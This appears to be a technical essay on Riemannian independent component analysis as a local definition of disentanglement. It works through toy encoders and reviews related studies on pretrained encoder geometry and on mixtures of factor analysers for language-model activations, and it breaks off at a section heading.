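The eigenvalue λ is the second derivative of the log density along its eigenvector, with distance measured by the metric. For a bell curve, λ is −1 divided by the variance, so a strongly negative value means the data thin out quickly in that direction. A value near zero means the log density is almost straight in that direction, and a positive value means it curves upwards.

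If all the eigenvalues are different, the factors are unique apart from their order and signs. Unlike classical ICA, the method also fixes their scale, because every direction must have length 1. If two eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of their two directions solves the problem equally well. If they are nearly equal, small estimation errors can change the directions a lot. For example, with eigenvalues of −1 and −1.01, an error of 0.01 in the mixed second derivative turns the directions by 32 degrees. With eigenvalues of −0.25 and −1, the same error turns them by less than 1 degree.

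The method can't single out a pair of directions for the original two-pixel photographs. Lamp and paint are uniformly distributed and h recovers them perfectly, so log ρ is constant, and D and both its eigenvalues are zero. Any two perpendicular directions therefore meet the method's criterion, including blends of lamp and paint. If lamp and paint instead follow independent normal distributions with standard deviations 0.2 and 0.1, the eigenvalues are −25 and −100, and the method picks out the lamp and paint directions.

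If the photographer also tends to use bright lamps for dark mugs, the answer changes again. With a correlation of −0.5 between lamp and paint, the first direction darkens the paint by 0.03 for every 0.1 that it brightens the lamp. Correlated factors are therefore a problem for the local definition, as they are for the global one.

*Principal Manifold Flows* (Cunningham et al., 2022) had already looked for directions at individual data points, but its method needed a normalizing flow, a generative model with an exact inverse. According to the survey *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024), the method uses the eigenvectors of FFᵀ, where F is the Jacobian of the flow's decoder. The inverse of FFᵀ is the pullback metric of the flow's encoder, so these eigenvectors reflect how embedding distance compares with pixel distance. RICA instead compares the metric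 with the shape of the data density. For the toy decoder at (0.75, 1.5), the leading eigenvector of FFᵀ points 17 degrees above the mug-pixel axis, so it mixes the paint direction (0 degrees) with the lamp direction (63 degrees).

### Three encoders for the same data

The encoder's role is easiest to see with a Gaussian that has variance 4 along x₁, variance 1 along x₂ and no correlation. Its log density is −x₁²/8 − x₂²/2 plus a constant, so its matrix of second derivatives is diagonal, with entries −1/4 and −1. For a linear encoder, g is the same everywhere, so there is no curvature to correct for and D equals this matrix.

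| Encoder | Rows of g | Eigenvalues | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁, x₂) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | −1/4 and −1 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| (x₁ + x₂, x₂) | (1, 1), (1, 2) | −0.19 and −1.31 | (1, 0.31) and (1, −0.81) |
| (x₁/2, x₂) | (1/4, 0), (0, 1) | −1 and −1 | Any pair at right angles under g |

The directions in the table show only where each factor points and still need scaling to length 1.

The identity encoder returns the original axes. For the second encoder, the eigenvalues solve λ² + 1.5λ + 0.25 = 0, and the two directions are 56 degrees apart in the data plane. In the embedding, they map to (1.31, 0.31) and (0.19, −0.81), which are at right angles, as the metric requires. The third encoder divides x₁ by its standard deviation, so the embeddings have equal variance in every direction. After this step, known as whitening, nothing distinguishes one pair of axes from another.

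For Gaussian data and a linear encoder, RICA gives the same directions as principal component analysis of the embeddings. The second encoder's embeddings have principal variances of about 5.24 and 0.76, so the eigenvalues are about −1/5.24 and −1/0.76. The mixed second derivatives are zero everywhere in this case, so the factors are fully independent.

The first two encoders have unique answers because a metric fixes the units, which makes differences in variance informative. Classical ICA leaves the units free, so it can't separate two Gaussian sources even when their variances differ.

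But the units come from the encoder, and for many encoders they are partly arbitrary. The three encoders in the table are invertible linear transformations of each other, so they carry the same information. If a classifier's last layer multiplies the embedding h by a matrix U, we can replace h with Ah and U with UA⁻¹ for any invertible A without changing any prediction. The factors can change completely, as the table shows. RICA's factors therefore depend on how the embedding is scaled as well as on the classifier. They are easier to defend when training compares embeddings by distance or dot product, as contrastive learning does, because the scaling then affects the loss.

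The blending weight has a similar effect. Let the encoder output only x₁ + x₂, for the same Gaussian data. The blended metric has rows (1, w) and (w, 1), which gives these results:

| w | Eigenvalues | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.23 and −1.43 | (1, 0.15) and (1, −1.65) |
| 0.9 | −0.21 and −6.37 | (1, 0.23) and (1, −1.07) |

As w approaches 1, the second direction approaches (1, −1), along which the encoder's output doesn't change. Its eigenvalue grows without limit in magnitude, reaching about −63 at w = 0.99. The metric assigns very little length to steps in that direction, so one unit of distance along it crosses a large part of the data. Ranking factors by the magnitude of their eigenvalues would therefore put first the direction that least affects the encoder's output.

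### Passing the condition without being independent

Pointwise disentanglement follows from independence, but the reverse doesn't hold. Take the identity encoder and a density proportional to

exp(−s₁²/2 − s₂² − s₁²s₂²).

The mixed second derivative of the log density is −4s₁s₂, which is zero at the origin. The other two second derivatives there are −1 and −2, so the eigenvalues differ, and RICA returns the two axes as the unique factors. Yet the components are dependent, because the spread of s₂ changes with s₁. For a given s₁, s₂ is Gaussian with variance 1/(2 + 2s₁²), which is 0.5 when s₁ = 0 but only 0.1 when s₁ = 2.

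The evenly covered sphere fails in the same way. Every orientation of the map passes the test at the pole, but the density on the map, sin r / r, is not exactly a bell curve, so no orientation makes the two map coordinates independent in any neighbourhood of the pole.

Every smooth encoder and density satisfies pointwise disentanglement for some V, because the eigenvalue problem always has a solution. Even an encoder with random weights passes. Cunningham describes pointwise disentanglement as a necessary condition to check because we don't know in advance which models fail to disentangle their data, but the condition can't identify those models. It is better understood as a rule for choosing directions. To learn whether an encoder separates factors, we would have to check something further, such as whether the mixed second derivatives stay small away from the base point, or whether each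 direction changes a single recognisable property.

### One base point at a time

Working locally means giving up a single coordinate system for all the data. Around any red object, hue has a normal coordinate that measures how far and in which direction the hue has moved round the colour wheel. This coordinate works up to half a turn either way. A cyan object is exactly half a turn from red, where the two directions meet, so it needs its own base point. Local coordinates avoid the jump that a global hue coordinate must have somewhere, but they leave us with many small coordinate systems and no rule for joining them.

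The same property may have different directions at different base points. With the dependent density above, the factors at the origin lie along the axes. At the point (0.5, 0.5), the eigenvalues are −0.88 and −3.12, and the directions have turned by 32 degrees. We also can't rely on the order of the eigenvalues to match factors, since two eigenvalues can cross as we move between base points. To claim that the first factor of one photograph is the first factor of another, we have to match them another way, such as by looking at what each one changes. Cunningham leaves open whether one can build global interpretations that agree with RICA around each point.

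We also don't assume that the sources are fully independent. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) shows that the sources in a linear model, where one mixing matrix applies to all the data, remain identifiable if they are pairwise mean independent. This means that the average of one source doesn't change with the value of another. No weaker form of independence is enough. The dependent density above is pairwise mean independent, because s₂ averages zero whatever the value of s₁.

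Pointwise disentanglement requires much less than this, since it restricts second derivatives at one point and doesn't constrain averages over the data. It can still give a unique answer because the metric, unlike the distribution, determines which directions are perpendicular and how long each one is.

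## Does the local definition work, and can it be applied to real encoders?

RICA needs a metric and a density as inputs. Cunningham's paper applies it only to artificial data for which both have exact formulas. The experiments test whether the method finds known sources.

### Recovering known sources

The data lie in four kinds of space: the sphere, hyperbolic space, the flat torus and the space of positive-definite matrices. In hyperbolic space, shortest paths from a point spread apart faster than they do in flat space. On the flat torus, every coordinate is an angle that repeats after a full turn. Positive-definite matrices are symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues are all positive. The matrices here are 8 by 8, so their space has 36 dimensions, while the other spaces have 32.

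Cunningham drew independent sources s from logistic distributions, which look like bell curves with heavier tails. The first source had a scale of 0.3, and each later one had 0.85 times the scale of the source before it. A random set of perpendicular directions V at a fixed base point x₀ turned the sources into an initial velocity, and the geodesic with that velocity led to the data point:

x = exp_x₀(Vs).

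The sources are the data's normal coordinates by construction. They are also fully independent, which is more than pointwise disentanglement requires. Each run used 10,000 data points, and the results are averages over five choices of V and five random seeds.

The main score pairs each recovered source with a true one and averages the absolute correlations, so a perfect recovery scores 1. RICA was compared with two baselines: FastICA, a standard algorithm for linear mixtures, and a provably identifiable version of nonlinear ICA that allows only conformal maps, which preserve angles. Both baselines received the same data in two coordinate systems for each space.

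| Space | Coordinates | RICA | FastICA | Conformal ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | Stereographic map | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Sphere | Position in the surrounding space | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Hyperbolic | Poincaré ball | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Hyperbolic | Lorentz coordinates | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Torus | Angles | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Torus | Sines and cosines of the angles | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
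| Positive-definite matrices | Entries of the matrix logarithm | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Positive-definite matrices | Entries of the matrix | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

FastICA scores higher when the coordinates make the problem closer to linear. With angles on the torus, or with the matrix logarithm, the data are a linear mixture of the sources (unless an angle wraps round), and FastICA gets almost everything right. Its score falls from 0.99 to 0.54 when the same data are given as sines and cosines, and to 0.38 with the raw matrix entries. Conformal ICA recovers only the large sources when trained on the unscaled data, because the smallest source has about 1/150 of the largest one's scale. In a repeat with about 64 dimensions, its score dropped to roughly 0.5 even in the more convenient coordinates, while RICA's stayed at 1.00.

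RICA's perfect scores are much weaker evidence than they look. Cunningham ran RICA in only one coordinate system per space, shown in the upper row of each pair. The matching score in the lower row follows from the theory, because the disentanglement tensor D gives the same directions in any coordinates.

RICA also had the true metric and the true density, while FastICA had only the data points. For the published results, Cunningham even computed D from the true directions:

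D = V⁻ᵀ Λ V⁻¹,

where Λ is the diagonal matrix of the sources' second derivatives. This is a legitimate shortcut, and it agreed with the full calculation wherever both were feasible. But if we put this D into the eigenvalue problem Dv = λgv, the solutions are the columns of V, as a line of algebra shows. The experiment confirms that the algebra and the software are right. It can't tell us whether anyone could estimate D from 10,000 data points, or whether RICA's directions would mean anything for data that didn't come from RICA's own model. No pretrained encoder took part, and none of the metrics came from a neural network.

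### Two ways to fail

RICA needs the eigenvalues of D to differ. At zero, the log density of a logistic source with scale b has second derivative −1/(2b²), so the first two sources, with scales 0.3 and 0.255, have eigenvalues of about −5.6 and −7.7. Cunningham narrowed the gaps by raising the ratio between neighbouring scales from 0.6 to 0.999, where the first two eigenvalues differ by 0.01. RICA stayed accurate down to a small gap and then failed, while FastICA's accuracy declined sooner.

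In that test, however, raising the ratio from 0.85 to 0.999 both narrows the gap and moves the data farther from the base point. The typical distance is about 1 unit at 0.85 and about 3 at 0.999, where all 32 sources are almost equally large. On a sphere of radius 1, all the geodesics from a pole meet again at the opposite pole, 3.14 units away, so at 0.999 many points lie close to the limit of the normal coordinates or beyond it. Some of the decline may come from distance rather than from the narrow gap.

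Cunningham tested distance separately by raising the scale of the first source from 0.05 to 2 with the ratio fixed at 0.85. At a scale of 1, the typical distance on the sphere is about 3.4. A point past the opposite pole has a shorter route back to the base point, so the logarithmic map returns the velocity of the wrong path and the recovered sources are wrong. We know where this limit is on the sphere, but for a trained encoder we would have to find it separately around each base point.

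### What stands in the way

Cunningham says RICA requires too much computation for typical pretrained models. The pullback metric contains first derivatives of the encoder, and its curvature depends on second derivatives of the metric, so the calculation needs third derivatives of the encoder. For a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, D has about 151 million entries, and computing it involves almost two trillion first derivatives of the metric.

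Following the factors can also be difficult. For a two-dimensional illustration, Cunningham replaced the original metric with a smoothed one because the exponential and logarithmic maps were numerically unstable in the region shown.

The other obstacle is that RICA requires the second derivatives of the log density at the base point, and nobody has a formula for the density of natural photographs. We could train a normalizing flow to estimate it, but a flow is a generative model. RICA would use only the flow's density, so we wouldn't need to assume that its latents are factors. But we would still need a good generative model of the data, and avoiding that was much of the point of the local definition.

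### Reading a density from the encoder

*Gaussian Embeddings* (Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) proposes getting the density from the encoder itself. The argument is about joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to predict the embedding of one view of an image from the embedding of another. Giving every image the same embedding would make this trivially easy, so the training also rewards embeddings that spread out. The paper counts DINOv2, I-JEPA and MetaCLIP (a relative of CLIP) as JEPAs.

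If the data crowd together in some places and the embeddings end up evenly spread, the encoder must stretch the crowded regions more than the sparse ones. The singular values of its Jacobian measure this stretching. The Jacobian turns a tiny ball of inputs into an ellipsoid, and each singular value σₖ is the stretching factor along one of the ellipsoid's axes. For a one-to-one encoder with evenly spread embeddings, the data density is proportional to the product of the singular values, so its logarithm is, up to a constant,

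JEPA-SCORE(x) = log σ₁ + log σ₂ + … + log σᵣ,

where r is the number of nonzero singular values.

The two-pixel photographs meet these conditions exactly, because the encoder h spreads them evenly over a rectangle of lamp and paint values. The product of h's singular values is 1/x₂, where x₂ is the wall pixel, so the JEPA-SCORE is 0 when the lamp is at 1 and −0.69 when it is at 2. These scores imply that the second photograph has half the density of the first, which matches the actual densities of 0.83 and 1.67.

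Real encoders depart from these conditions in two ways. They are trained to produce embeddings with a Gaussian distribution rather than an even spread. Balestriero and colleagues point out that in many dimensions, nearly all of a Gaussian lies close to a sphere and is spread evenly over it. This approximation is good for the lengths of the embeddings but rougher for their log density. With 768 dimensions, the log density still has a standard deviation of about 20 across embeddings, and the score leaves this variation out.

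Real encoders also map many images to the same embedding. The distribution of embeddings then constrains only a total over those images. Balestriero and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder can raise the product of singular values for some of them and lower it for others without changing that distribution. So the score needn't follow the density along the directions that the encoder ignores, which are the great majority for most encoders.

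In tests on mixtures of Gaussians with 64 to 512 dimensions, the score's correlation with the true log density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94. For pretrained encoders, there is no true density to compare with, so the checks were qualitative. Among ImageNet photographs of birds, flying birds got high scores and perched ones low scores. For models with large training sets, handwritten digits and pictures of galaxies tended to score lower than ImageNet photographs.

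A correlation of this kind would be enough for ranking images from common to rare, but RICA needs second derivatives, and a small error in a function can be a large error in its second derivative. Suppose the true log density is −s²/2, for data that follow a standard bell curve, and the estimate is

−s²/2 + 0.05 cos(10s).

The correlation between the two is about 0.999, but the estimate's second derivative is −6 instead of −1 at s = 0, and about +4 at s = 0.31. Using this density estimate in RICA would give the wrong eigenvalues and, in several dimensions, the wrong directions.

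Applications of the score so far rely on its ranking. *Beyond Generative Priors* (Park and Um, 2026) uses it to steer an image generator towards rare images. Even for this, computing the exact singular values took too much compute, so the paper estimates only about ten of the largest. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, birds and planes made up 84 per cent of the 25 lowest-scoring images, and many of them were ostriches and stealth aircraft. *LeCellModel* (2026) uses the score as a stand-in for density in a model of gene activity in single cells. Neither use requires accurate second derivatives. Using only ten singular values would be risky in RICA because the hundreds of omitted terms may curve differently from the ten it keeps.

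### Encoders with Gaussian embeddings

Even an exact density wouldn't help with an encoder whose embeddings are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) argue that this is the best distribution for embeddings when the later tasks are unknown. Suppose two sets of embeddings carry the same information and have the same total variance, but only one has equal variance in every direction. A linear probe fitted to the unequal set has higher total variance in its estimated weights. With the usual penalty on large weights, there is also always some task on which it has more bias. For probes that average over nearby embeddings, they prove that the equal-variance Gaussian is the unique best choice under their assumptions.

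The LeJEPA training method projects the embeddings onto random lines and penalises departures from a standard bell curve along each line. A linear probe on an encoder trained this way reached 79 per cent accuracy on ImageNet.

Suppose this training succeeds perfectly, and the encoder is smooth and one-to-one with as many outputs as inputs. The normal coordinates are then the embedding z itself, shifted and perhaps rotated, and the log density of z is

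log p(z) = −(z₁² + … + z_d²)/2 + constant.

At every base point and for every rotation of the axes, its second derivatives are −1 along each axis and its mixed second derivatives are zero. All the eigenvalues of D are therefore −1, and any set of perpendicular directions meets the definition of the factors of variation. Whitening had the same effect in the earlier linear example, but here the encoder can be arbitrarily nonlinear.

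If we use JEPA-SCORE as the log density, the eigenvalues coincide again, this time at zero. RICA divides the data density by √det g. For a one-to-one encoder, the logarithm of √det g is the sum of the logarithms of the singular values, which is JEPA-SCORE. The division therefore subtracts JEPA-SCORE from itself and leaves a constant, so D is zero everywhere. This means JEPA-SCORE can't supply the missing density for the encoders that best satisfy its assumptions.

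The conflict arises because a linear probe works equally well however we rotate the embedding, so training an embedding for linear probes does nothing to preserve a preferred set of axes. RICA infers preferred axes from the shape of the density, so it can't find any if the density is perfectly round.

Most existing encoders are far from this ideal. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, measured how evenly the variance of the embeddings is spread over their dimensions, on a scale where 1 means perfectly even. The four DINOv2 models scored between 0.14 and 0.29, and most of the other 22 encoders scored below 0.15. The variance differs greatly across dimensions, so the eigenvalues probably aren't all equal. The study did not include LeJEPA.

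The blended metric can also break the tie, but for an unwelcome reason. Suppose the data are Gaussian, and a linear encoder keeps the leading principal components of the pixels and rescales each to variance 1. Along a component with pixel variance v, the eigenvalue is

λ = −1 / (w + (1 − w)v),

where w is the weight on the encoder's part of the metric. With w = 0.9, components with pixel variances of 100 and 4 have eigenvalues of −0.09 and −0.77, and RICA returns the principal components of the pixels. The encoder had made these components equivalent, and they differ now only because the blend includes ordinary pixel distance. Anyone who applies RICA to an encoder of this kind should check whether the same directions come out with no encoder at all.

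Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that LeJEPA's embeddings recover the latents up to a linear map in a broad class of worlds, in which the latents change over time with random additive noise. According to *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026), their framework guarantees this in ordinary flat space only for Gaussian latents. For latents of another shape, such as the direction from which a camera views an object or the two joint angles of a robot arm, the same paper finds that the training target should match the latents' geometry.

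Even with a better-matched target, RICA couldn't pick out single latents. If a one-to-one encoder spreads the data evenly over a sphere or a flat torus, the density is constant and the curvature is the same in every direction, so the eigenvalues are again equal. Picking out single latents in these cases requires information that isn't in the density, such as pairs of video frames that differ in only some of the latents.

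### Measured metrics

The metric is easier to obtain than the density because it needs only first derivatives of the encoder. Chung and Kim estimated the leading singular values of the pixel-to-embedding Jacobian for 26 pretrained vision encoders and summarised them as an effective rank:

(σ₁ + … + σₖ)² / (σ₁² + … + σₖ²).

The result is k if the encoder responds equally strongly along all k directions, and close to 1 if a single direction dominates.

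They compared the effective rank with accuracy on a task in which an encoder has to match images by which shape is in which position, even though the colours differ. Across the 26 encoders, the effective rank had a correlation of 0.69 with accuracy, while a measure of how evenly the embeddings as a whole are spread had a correlation of only 0.11. Barlow Twins, which learns by reducing correlations between its outputs, had a rank of 28.8 and an accuracy of 44.6 per cent. Three CLIP models had ranks of 19 to 22 and accuracies of about 13 per cent.

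This supports one part of RICA's design. Two encoders can have similar distributions of embeddings and still respond very differently to small changes in an image, so a definition based only on the distribution would miss that difference. Effective rank isn't a measure of disentanglement, though. One version of MAE had a rank of 27.9 but an accuracy of only 18.2 per cent. Training also lowered the rank of every model, from an average of 31 with random weights to 18 (on random-noise images), so a high rank alone doesn't indicate that an encoder has learned anything. The three most accurate encoders were the only ones with the ResNet-50 architecture, which may explain part of the correlation. But Chung and Kim again found a correlation of 0.69 among 13 versions of CLIP, on a test with natural photographs and captions.

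Bond, Özlü and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces*, measured a metric on the features at an intermediate layer of a vision transformer. The metric describes how strongly small changes in those features affect the final output, such as a depth map or a summary vector for the image. A typical set of features has 257 × 768 = 197,376 numbers, so the full metric would have about 40 billion entries. They estimated which directions affect the output most without storing the full metric, by multiplying the Jacobian by about 140 chosen vectors and its transpose by the same number.

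How much the metric can be compressed depends on the output. For the depth maps of Depth Anything V2, the 20 most important directions accounted for about 96 per cent of the sensitivity. For the summary vector of DINOv2, measured from layer 10, they accounted for only 33 per cent of the sensitivity, which was spread over an effective 270 directions. The summary vector is the output most like the embeddings discussed here, so replacing its metric with a short list of directions would lose most of the information that RICA needs.

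Bond and colleagues also tested how much their results depend on the distance measure used on outputs, which matters for RICA because the embedding's units are partly arbitrary. For a model that estimates camera position, they replaced ordinary distance with one suited to rotations, and the ranking of image regions by importance hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.995). This is reassuring for that model, whose output has only nine numbers, but it is weak evidence about an embedding with hundreds of dimensions that someone could stretch or shear arbitrarily.

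For language, in *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings*, Konior, Quemy and colleagues (2026) took token embeddings from the ninth layer of BERT, an older language model that reads whole sentences at once. They trained a small network to compress each embedding from 768 dimensions to 64 and used that network's Jacobian to compute a metric for each token. They averaged these metrics over all the tokens in a sentence and used the result to classify the sentence.

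Averaging the token embeddings gave a score of 0.731 on a test of whether sentences are grammatical, and this method raised it to 0.782. The score is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose by about 0.04 on two other tasks. But when Konior and colleagues used a small network with random, untrained weights, they still got a little over half of the improvement on all three tasks. Much of the gain therefore comes from applying a nonlinear function to each token and averaging the results in a suitable way. The metric also comes from the small network rather than from BERT, so the experiment doesn't show which changes to a sentence BERT is sensitive to.

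None of these three studies computed how the metric changes from one input to the next, which is what RICA's curvature term requires.

### How far a local description reaches

Szymkowiak and colleagues provide the best evidence on how large a step the metric at one image can describe. Their ratio compares the true movement of the embedding f with the prediction, averaged over random directions u of length 1:

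r(η) = average of |f(x + ηu) − f(x)|² / (η² × average of |Ju|²),

where η is the size of the step and J is the encoder's Jacobian at the image x. The rise to a peak and later fall in trained encoders means that steps of moderate size move the embedding further than the metric predicts.

In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the peak appeared early in training and then changed little. Neither the network with shuffled labels nor one trained on random noise had a comparable peak. The shuffled-label network reached 89.5 per cent accuracy on its training images but only 10.6 per cent on new ones, which is chance level for ten classes. The peak therefore seems to depend on learning a pattern that the images share.

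This is a problem for local methods because a useful encoder bends in a way that one that only memorises doesn't. Adversarial training moves the peak outwards mainly by making the encoder less sensitive to small changes, reducing the predicted squared movement by a factor of about 2,000. The metric is then valid over a longer distance partly because the encoder responds so little to small changes.

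The ratio is also a generous test because, for each random direction, Szymkowiak and colleagues included the opposite one, which removes a source of error from the average. For example, if an encoder has the single output x², the metric at x = 1 predicts a squared movement of 0.04 for a step of 0.1 either way. The true values are 0.0441 for the step up and 0.0361 for the step down, each about 10 per cent from the prediction, but their average is only 0.25 per cent above it. These errors don't cancel when someone follows one factor in one direction, so the metric may become inaccurate sooner than the ratio suggests.

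Following a geodesic avoids part of the problem because the calculation updates the metric at every step, but the directions still come from derivatives at the base point. To test them on a real encoder, we would have to recompute the factors a short distance away and check whether their directions had changed.

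## What does local analysis find inside language models?

RICA lacks a usable density for photographs and text, but anyone who can run a language model can collect millions of activations from one layer and fit a density to them. Some researchers now do this region by region, with separate directions of variation in each region. A sparse autoencoder instead uses one list of directions for the whole activation space. One list may not be enough, because several recent studies have found properties that have no single direction with the same meaning everywhere in that space.

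### Curved feature sets

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that differ mainly in one property, such as the day of the week, an age, a temperature or a colour. They ran the prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, and applied principal component analysis to the activations at layer 19. The activations for days lay on a closed loop, and those for colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around the bowl.

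No single direction works everywhere on a loop. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Thursday to Friday point 154 degrees apart. Adding a "next day" direction learned from Mondays to a Thursday activation would therefore push it almost backwards.

The prompts varied along one property, so principal component analysis was likely to find that property in some form. Steering gives better evidence that the model uses the curve. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually from the average for one value, such as Wednesday, to the average for a nearby one, such as Thursday, the probabilities of the relevant output words changed smoothly. They admit that calling these shapes manifolds is "partly hope", because nobody has shown that the shapes meet the strict geometric definition.

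A sparse autoencoder can represent a curve by using a small group of directions that span the space containing it, or by tiling it with many directions that are each active on a short stretch. Bhalla and colleagues found that real sparse autoencoders mix the two approaches, with many redundant directions active at once. They argue that this explains why steering with a single direction from a sparse autoencoder often fails, because moving the activation in a straight line takes it off the curve.

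*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) suggests why a network might represent a one-dimensional quantity along a curve. To break lines in the right place, a language model has to keep track of how many characters it has written. Counts such as 40 and 41 would be hard to tell apart on a short straight line, while giving every count its own direction would take as many dimensions as there are counts. The study found the counts on a rippling curve in a subspace with a few dimensions, which is a compromise between the two.

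*Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026) decodes a spherical map of the night sky from most of the open models it tested, which had about 100 billion parameters. On objects left out of the fit, the map explained up to 65–85 per cent of the variance in position, depending on the model, and the median error was as low as 12–21 degrees. If the objects covered the sphere evenly, RICA would again give equal eigenvalues, which seems right because a sphere has no natural pair of axes.

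The best argument for choosing directions locally comes from *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), which examines how activations represent the mean and spread of a distribution. If the two had separate global representations, one could predict the activation for any combination by adding a shift for each to a common starting point. The study measured these shifts around a mean of 500 and a spread of 100, and the predicted activations didn't match the real ones elsewhere. The best readout directions also rotated as the mean changed, so a direction that works at one mean can't simply be reused at another, even though mean and spread can vary independently.

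### A mixture of factor analysers

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the activation space into regions and find a few directions of variation in each. They use a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model from the 1990s. Its formula for an activation x in region k is

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε.

Here μₖ is the centre of the region. The columns of Wₖ, called loadings, are the directions in which activations in the region vary together. The vector z holds one number for each loading, drawn from independent standard bell curves, and ε is Gaussian noise that is independent in each coordinate. If Ψ is the diagonal matrix of noise variances, which all regions share, then region k has the covariance matrix

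Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ.

The density of all activations is a weighted sum of Gaussians, where the weight πₖ is the region's share of the data:

p(x) = π₁ N(x; μ₁, C₁) + … + π_K N(x; μ_K, C_K).

A factor analyser is a small generative model, and z is a generative latent because the model gives it a distribution. But z generates only an activation, and only within one region. The formula doesn't describe how the text arose. The mixture therefore replaces the classical theory's assumption about the data with an assumption about the shape of activations.

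Shafran and colleagues fitted twelve of these mixtures, three for each of four layers. The layers were 6 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B and 8 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B, about one third and two thirds of the way through each model. They used about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions for each layer's three mixtures, and ten loadings per region. They placed the initial centres by clustering 4 million activations, then used gradient descent to maximize the probability each mixture assigned to 100 million activations from The Pile, a large collection of text.

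After fitting the mixture, the method uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability that an activation belongs to each region. It then estimates z to express the activation as a region's centre plus an offset along that region's loadings.

The individual loadings are partly arbitrary because replacing Wₖ with WₖQ, where Q is a rotation, leaves the covariance unchanged. Linear ICA can't separate two Gaussian voices for the same reason. The fit determines the ten-dimensional subspace but not the axes within it, so Shafran and colleagues treat the subspace as the meaningful unit.

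### What regions and directions mean

Some regions were narrow, covering a single word in different contexts, and others covered a broad theme. One broad region in Llama contains film and fiction genres. Moving an activation towards its centre makes words like "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" more likely. Adding one loading promotes "fantasy", "RPG" and "realms", and adding another promotes "detective", "espionage" and "spy". In a narrow region for the word "National", one loading promotes sports leagues and another promotes committees and congresses.

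Gemma's regions were more often narrow, while Llama's stayed mostly broad even with 32,000 regions. Directions in broad regions tended to separate meanings, while those in narrow regions more often separated grammatical or typographic forms. A language model, GPT-5-mini, labeled both the regions and the directions. People checking a sample agreed perfectly on whether a region was broad or narrow, but their agreement on whether a direction concerned meaning or form was only 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The findings about regions are therefore more reliable than those about directions.

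A broad concept often covers several neighbouring regions. Separate regions for happiness and surprise, for example, belong to a larger neighbourhood of emotions. For 61 per cent of the 670 regions checked, at least one of the three nearest regions had the same theme, and for 20 per cent all three did. Neighbouring flat regions can together approximate a curved set. For example, twelve equal straight segments with their ends on a circle are never further from the circle than 3.4 per cent of its radius. However, each segment points in a different direction, and the mixture does not record that they belong to one circle.

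Shafran and colleagues compared the mixture with sparse autoencoders by splitting activations into parts and measuring how much of the total length came from parts that made sense in context. The share was 96 per cent for the mixture and 29 per cent for the autoencoders, but the tests for making sense differed. An autoencoder direction passed if its written description fitted the text. The mixture's local offset passed if the activation shared a concept with its nearest neighbours in the region, which doesn't require anyone to name what a direction does.

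A simple description is also less useful if it leaves out much of the activation. According to the study's text, the sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately in every setting. In its table of errors, however, the autoencoders did better only at Gemma's layer 6 and Llama's layer 22, and the largest mixture did better at the other two layers.

### Finding the variable behind an answer

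Shafran and colleagues then tested whether the parts of the mixture correspond to variables that the language model uses. They replaced the part of an activation that supposedly holds a variable and checked whether the model's answer changed as it should. They used two sets of tasks, RAVEL and MCQA. In RAVEL, the variable is the continent, country or language associated with an entity. In MCQA, it is a pointer to the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question.

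In the table, DBM uses labelled examples to choose which components of the activation to replace, and DAS uses them to learn a subspace. The mixture and the sparse autoencoders learn their parts without labels, but a selection step then uses labels to pick out the relevant ones. The scores are percentages.

| Model | Variable | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
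| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
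| Llama-3.1-8B | Answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the sparse autoencoders in every row. But it had an advantage, because Shafran and colleagues fitted new, much smaller mixtures to the benchmark's training examples and reported the best of several settings.

Shafran and colleagues ran two further tests of whether the division into regions matters. On RAVEL, a single factor analyser for the whole space matched the mixture, so those results don't specifically support the local view. In Gemma, the region centres alone were also enough, with scores of 86, 64 and 59. On MCQA, the single factor analyser scored only about 35 per cent in both models, and using only the centres cut Gemma's score from 80 to 39. Shafran and colleagues conclude that harder variables require local directions.

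The scores for principal component analysis cast doubt on that conclusion. This method also uses one set of directions for the whole space, yet it scored 77.9 and 74.3 per cent on MCQA, and the second score is higher than the mixture's. The single factor analyser may have failed because it had too few directions, rather than because they were global. It had at most 50, the same number as one region of the mixture, while the mixture had at least 100 regions, each with its own directions.

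### Steering towards a region

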